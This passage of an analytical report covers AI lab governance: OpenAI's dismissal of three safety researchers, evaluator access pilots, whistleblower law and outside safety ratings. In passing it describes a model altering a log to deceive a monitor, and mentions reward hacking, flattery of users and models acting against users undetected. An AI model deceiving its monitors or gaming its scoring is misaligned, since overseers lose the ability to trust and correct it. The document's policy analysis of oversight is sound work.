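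They published the four-page letter on 8 October and addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it they denied leaking concerns to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra models might be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak believed close communication with evaluators was within company policy at a time when rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, admit outside auditors as it had promised and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts.

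OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quotes OpenAI denying that it fires employees for raising concerns. A research leader's internal memo praised their work and agreed with the recommendations in their letter. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) likewise reports no more specific reasons from the company.

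These accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak could have broken a rule by sending METR something he believed his job allowed him to share. If the rules were changing during the investigation, an accidental breach is more likely, and OpenAI's statement that its policies were clear is harder to accept. All three had posted in September about safety or slowing AI development, so the timing fits their suspicion of retaliation, but The Information's article had also just given OpenAI a reason to look for a leak.

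Wang's account would be the easiest to test, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should have left records. Testing Korbak's would require his messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent each one. Neither side has published this evidence.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could discourage its remaining staff from talking to outsiders. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke, or which exchange with an evaluator broke it, may decide it is safest to say very little. The three say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, which is credible as a report of what they have heard but does not show how many people feel this way.

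### Secrecy rules and promised access

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so staff whose work consists of disclosing things to a third party need to know what they are authorised to share. The policy lets staff report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, but this does not cover conversations with METR, which is a private organisation. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the confidentiality and publication terms OpenAI had published for outside testers. Those terms bind the tester and don't necessarily tell an employee how to answer a tester's unexpected question.

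On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter citing reports that OpenAI had limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI then set out principles for assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, it had therefore promised outside evaluators this access but had not yet agreed the terms with them.

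OpenAI announced the terms on 16 November as part of a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI behaviour. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Only employees OpenAI has approved in advance may speak freely with Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

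OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and may ask OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the term that makes this restriction tolerable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

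Transluce negotiated six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment and controls its own report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI decides on any request for further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot with Apollo. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

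A company can reasonably keep secrets and still admit evaluators, as banks do with auditors. But somebody has to decide which rule applies to a conversation before it takes place. OpenAI's list of approved employees settles this for the pilot. Approved researchers now have some protection against the accusation that Korbak says he faced, but evaluators lose the unplanned conversations in which someone mentions a problem nobody asked about.

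Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security usually investigates possible violations. Their investigators can establish whether a file left the company, but deciding whether an evaluator needed the file to assess a model takes knowledge of alignment research. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who ran the investigation that led to the dismissals or whether anyone with that knowledge advised on it.

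### Meta's lawyers and research on young users

Former Meta employees have accused the company's lawyers of rewriting research on child safety, an example of how a legal department might affect inconvenient findings. None of the OpenAI accounts above includes that accusation.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of young users. Current and former employees had also given documents to Congress. The Washington Post reported that these contained advice to involve lawyers in sensitive studies, so that legal privilege would protect the communications, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in written findings. Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager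 said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a superior ordered the recording and the notes destroyed.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the employees had chosen a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. On the interview, Meta cited privacy laws that require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

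The privacy explanation is serious, because a lawyer could properly insist on deleting a child's data. But it doesn't fully explain why notes of the teenager's claim had to be deleted too, if they were. The number of approved studies doesn't settle the main allegation, since a company can approve a study and then soften its conclusions. The documents make this account stronger than testimony alone would, although the employees chose which ones to disclose.

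The comparison with AI companies has limits. Meta's researchers were studying harm to customers at a company already facing lawsuits over children's safety, while alignment researchers often study models that nobody outside the company has used. But OpenAI and Anthropic now also face lawsuits and subpoenas, which gives them more reason to leave some findings unwritten or keep them under legal privilege. To detect similar editing at an AI company, an investigator would need successive drafts of an evaluation report with the lawyers' comments.

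### Who receives a concern inside a company

Under OpenAI's January policy, compliance staff receive alignment concerns that researchers can't resolve in their ordinary work. For example, OpenAI expects an engineer who finds that a model has altered a log to deceive a monitor to discuss it with colleagues first. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or report it, anonymously if they prefer, through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

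Compliance consults people with relevant expertise and asks whether the right decision-makers have enough information. It may conclude that they do and close the matter, or escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". For reports of misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy. The altered log could also become a misconduct case if an employee had intentionally violated a safety policy.

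The distinction is sensible, because people often disagree about a model's safety without anyone having done anything wrong. It also means that Compliance checks how a decision was reached, much as it does with a safety framework, and leaves the technical answer to others. This is still an improvement on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which sent complaints about business or policy choices to the teams responsible for those choices, so a researcher's complaint that a launch was unsafe might have gone to the people launching the model.

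The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company employees, called OpenAI's updated Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives, and found no way for an employee to appeal. It also cited advice from the National Whistleblower Center that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. At the time of AIWI's review in January, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published such a policy, so outsiders could not compare theirs.

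### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many alignment researchers and some compliance officers would qualify. An engineer on a product team who comes across an altered log might not, and a contractor would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

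A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

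An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak had reported a qualifying danger to a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet that standard. His messages to METR would not count as protected reports under SB 53.

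Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the reports that contain the accusation. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy met the basic requirements but did not commit the company to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice. Its policy also opens the anonymous line to all staff, which the law does not require.

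California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects more employees than SB 53 does but covers a narrower range of concerns. It protects any employee who reports information that they reasonably believe discloses a violation of a statute or regulation, whether they report it to the government or to someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. SB 53 indirectly extended this protection by making safety frameworks binding. A product engineer who reports that a large developer departed from its framework can rely on section 1102.5 even if they are not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

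The same engineer has a weaker claim if the company broke only a voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also affected which broken promises an employee can safely report when they separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. A company could miss a high standard it promised in a voluntary document and dismiss an employee who complained, without necessarily violating either law. The employee might still have a case if the company had also broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

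The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an online tool.

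The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap. As introduced in May 2025, it would protect staff who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI even if no law was broken. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it.

### Warnings about lawful conduct

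Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build AI. That month, the leaders of frontier AI companies also called for pacing AI development, with outside evaluators as a first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A departure like Coxon's is better evidence of what some insiders fear than of misconduct at a particular company. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act forbids a company to compete quickly, so his warning is not in itself an allegation that Anthropic broke the law, and a compliance team would have no violation to investigate.

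An employee who raised the same concern and wanted to keep their job would have little legal protection. The table covers employees who have reasonable grounds and tell a manager or a public authority.

| Concern | SB 53, for covered employees | California's general law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company departed from its binding framework | Protected | Protected | Protected if this also breaches the AI Act |
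| The company broke a voluntary safety promise | Only if it misled the public or created a specific catastrophic danger | Only if it also broke a law, for example by misleading the public | Only if this also breaches the AI Act |
| A model altered a log and nobody was harmed | Only if this reveals a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Only if the company then failed in a legal duty | Only if the company then failed in a duty under the Act |
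| Alignment researchers get too little computing power | Usually unprotected | Usually unprotected | Possibly protected, if the company cannot assess its risks as the Act requires |
| The whole industry is moving too fast | Unprotected without a specific danger | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Early evidence of misalignment tends to fall in the third row. A researcher may have one odd transcript and a suspicion about what it means, which justifies more tests but doesn't show a specific danger of fifty deaths. The researcher would normally take this evidence to colleagues or to an evaluator such as METR. SB 53 does not protect reports to evaluators, or to colleagues who lack the authority to investigate or correct the problem, so the researcher depends on the company's own promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that such promises may not be enforceable, because American technology companies usually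 reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

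## What interviews, surveys and outside ratings show

Whistleblowers and dismissed employees decide for themselves when to speak, so their accounts can't show how common a problem is. Some researchers have collected more systematic evidence by asking many people the same questions or scoring many companies against the same list. The interviews describe daily work most directly, but mostly at ordinary technology companies. The ratings assess named frontier developers but depend heavily on what those companies publish.

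### Compliance as seen from other departments

In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) report on one-hour interviews with fifteen people in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks and don't name the employers, which ranged from a firm with fewer than fifty staff to companies with more than 100,000.

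Ten of the fifteen participants described departments working in silos, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams often had little contact with operations, which limited their oversight. Some departments didn't want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should be. They particularly disliked maintaining the documentation, which they saw as a distraction from their main work. Three participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees, which some companies had formed to bring departments together.

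Participants also described incentives that fit the theory of symbolic compliance. Bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified, so employees could gain by doing the minimum or even lying. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Several participants said companies treat fines as an acceptable cost, and some thought a ban on the offending activity would work better.

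None of the fifteen worked in compliance or law, so all the complaints about compliance teams come from other departments. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, and none was a machine-learning engineer. A sample like this can identify common complaints, but ten out of fifteen people reporting a problem doesn't mean that two-thirds of companies have it.

Earlier research on AI ethics staff found similar difficulties. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd described "ethics owners", employees who have to turn public concern about technology into company procedures. In a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found unclear accountability and incentives that did not reward the work. Sanna Ali and colleagues reported in 2023 that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches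 and lost useful contacts whenever teams were reshuffled.

Launch pressure and reorganisation probably affect frontier developers too. OpenAI has broken up both its Superalignment and Preparedness teams, and when it responded to the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, information clearly did not reach the people in charge. The dislike of documentation could also matter, because researchers have to write most of an EU Model Report. But ethics staff usually review products that other people build, while many alignment researchers help to train the model and have more standing with the engineers. The people McCormack and colleagues interviewed also dealt mainly with issues like bias, privacy and security certificates. A better test would be to ask lawyers and researchers at the same frontier developer, separately, how they handled the same recent finding.

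### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI risk management. They gave each company 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

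These are low scores against a demanding standard, but most of the companies could do much better by adopting provisions that others have already published. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results. The median governance score is 20%, and a company that adopted the best provisions would score 75%.

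Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but the frameworks are much weaker on independent checks. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic scored well, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven scored zero on internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI scored very well for its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, but no company scored above 50% for a body that can challenge management's decisions. The frameworks describe the first line of the three lines model far better than the other two.

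Two companies give lawyers a defined role. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, includes its general counsel on the board that governs frontier AI. At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any result above a critical threshold to legal counsel, the chief security officer and the executive in charge of developing the model. Amazon's process could prevent an information gap about those results, but it would not help with an odd transcript that crosses no threshold.

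Alignment risk gets less attention than misuse or security. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. That may accurately reflect the state of the science, but it gives compliance officers very little to check.

The scores apply to the frameworks as they were in 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its pause commitments, and did not assess Anthropic's compliance framework. SaferAI has since updated its ratings. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

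### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their promises. For the July edition, seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June, and gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades.

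The table shows these grades next to the framework scores. "Existential safety" is the area closest to alignment because it covers plans for controlling future models, monitoring of internal use, and safety research.

| Company | Framework score, overall (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework score, governance | Index grade, overall (Future of Life Institute) | Index grade, governance | Index grade, existential safety |
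|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C | D+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- | D |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
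| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Not rated | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D- | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | Not rated | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings. The panel thought much better of Anthropic's governance than of its plans for controlling future models. It advised OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group on launches, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

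Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. The panel's views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the leading companies rank, but the flaw Mistral alleges could affect its own place at the bottom.

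### What companies told the institute

The institute also sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Company answers can't replace interviews with staff, but several concern the boundary between research and compliance.

OpenAI replied that it finished outside safety tests after a model was already in broad internal use. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. SB 53 would not necessarily require such a notice either.

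Google DeepMind described its safety framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a framework that requires less is easier to finish implementing, and Google DeepMind's scored only 12% on governance. OpenAI may also have been more candid. Its answer still raises a compliance question, since SB 53 already required the company to follow its framework, though some of the unfinished safeguards may have been for models it had not yet built.

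OpenAI also wrote that its incident response involved "close coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams". The institute sent out the survey in April, before the communication failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The company may have had the procedures it described, but the information still did not get through.

### Why a good document can outscore a well-run company

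Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks, so a company gets no credit for good practices it describes elsewhere or keeps private. For example, OpenAI scored 25% on whether staff can speak up, although in 2024 it had published a separate policy on raising concerns. A company also gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an audit even if the auditor lacks the skill to carry it out.

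xAI is a good example of the difference between promises and practice. It scored 75% on its commitment to publish risk information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, instead assessed what thirteen companies had actually disclosed about a leading model, using 100 indicators. xAI scored 14 out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about the model's risks or what it did to reduce them. The two ratings may not cover exactly the same period, since the transparency team assessed Grok 3 and xAI revised its framework in August 2025, but a reader of the framework alone would have expected much more.

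The average transparency score was 40, well below the previous year's. The fall may be partly because the team made several indicators stricter and rated some companies for the first time. The index also covers training data and environmental impact, so a company with a low score is not necessarily careless about alignment.

Stelling and colleagues rate Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks almost equally, but Google DeepMind scores much higher in the AI Safety Index. They attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework contains more explicit promises about modelling threats, while other raters also count research and model documentation. The index can also take conduct into account. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

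Even a broad outside rating cannot account for what a company has not disclosed. The first signs of trouble in OpenAI's hacking tests appeared before the index stopped collecting evidence, but OpenAI had not disclosed them, and the same edition ranked it first for risk assessment. That ranking may have been fair on the published evidence, which included an unusually wide range of tests, but the panel could not check whether warnings from those tests reached the people who could stop the tests.

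### What companies choose to study and publish

Research papers also give a view of companies' priorities, because publishing takes time and staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution.

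Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Only about 4% of all their generative AI papers, compared with 6% for universities, dealt with a group of risks in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, factual errors, copyright problems, and the risks of medical and financial applications.

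Strauss and colleagues see this as neglect, and blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Some of the neglected subjects are also alignment problems, since the researchers' keywords for behavioural risks include flattery of users and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. Out of an adjusted total of 1,527 papers, the companies published only about six on these behavioural risks and about seven on disclosure, auditing and standards, the subjects most useful to a compliance team.

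The numbers are small partly because of the method. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would miss relevant papers that used different ones. They excluded system cards, where companies report much of their testing, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Companies also do research they never publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was withholding work from competitors. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies want to discuss in public, but weaker evidence of how their researchers spend their time.

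### Comparing the years before and after regulation

The publication data end six months before California's governor signed SB 53, so they can't show whether the law changed anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has editions from before and after the law took effect. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Anthropic's score fell from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose.

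This is slight evidence that the law did not bring a large early benefit. The institute had also added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The panel criticised companies for weakening their pause commitments. The law might have prevented a steeper decline, or improved things that the panel could not see.

Researchers could extend the publication study through 2026 and compare the companies with the universities, which SB 53 does not regulate. Suppose the share of papers on monitoring rose from 10% to 16% at the companies and from 10% to 13% at the universities. The universities' increase would suggest that interest was growing anyway, so the law might account for the companies' additional three percentage points. But the Hugging Face attack, the EU Code and fear of lawsuits could also have affected companies more than universities. A company worried about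 lawsuits might also do more research but publish less of it.

Figures on staff and computing power would be more direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes. OpenAI also has not published its records of how it divided computing power.

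A useful dataset would include the numbers of alignment researchers and compliance staff, and each group's share of the company's workforce and computing power, at regular intervals starting well before the law. The shares matter because these companies grow so fast that a safety team can double and still become a smaller part of the business. If compliance staff grew while alignment research shrank as a share, that would support the worry that paperwork is displacing research. If both grew, regulation might be helping, though rising revenue or a frightening incident could have the same effect. The definitions would also need to stay fixed, because a count by team would have shown the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team as a loss even if every researcher had kept doing the same job.

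Outside auditors may be able to collect some of these figures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors with access to personnel and computing records could compare staffing before and after 2026 and check whether the people listed in a framework still do the jobs it assigns them.
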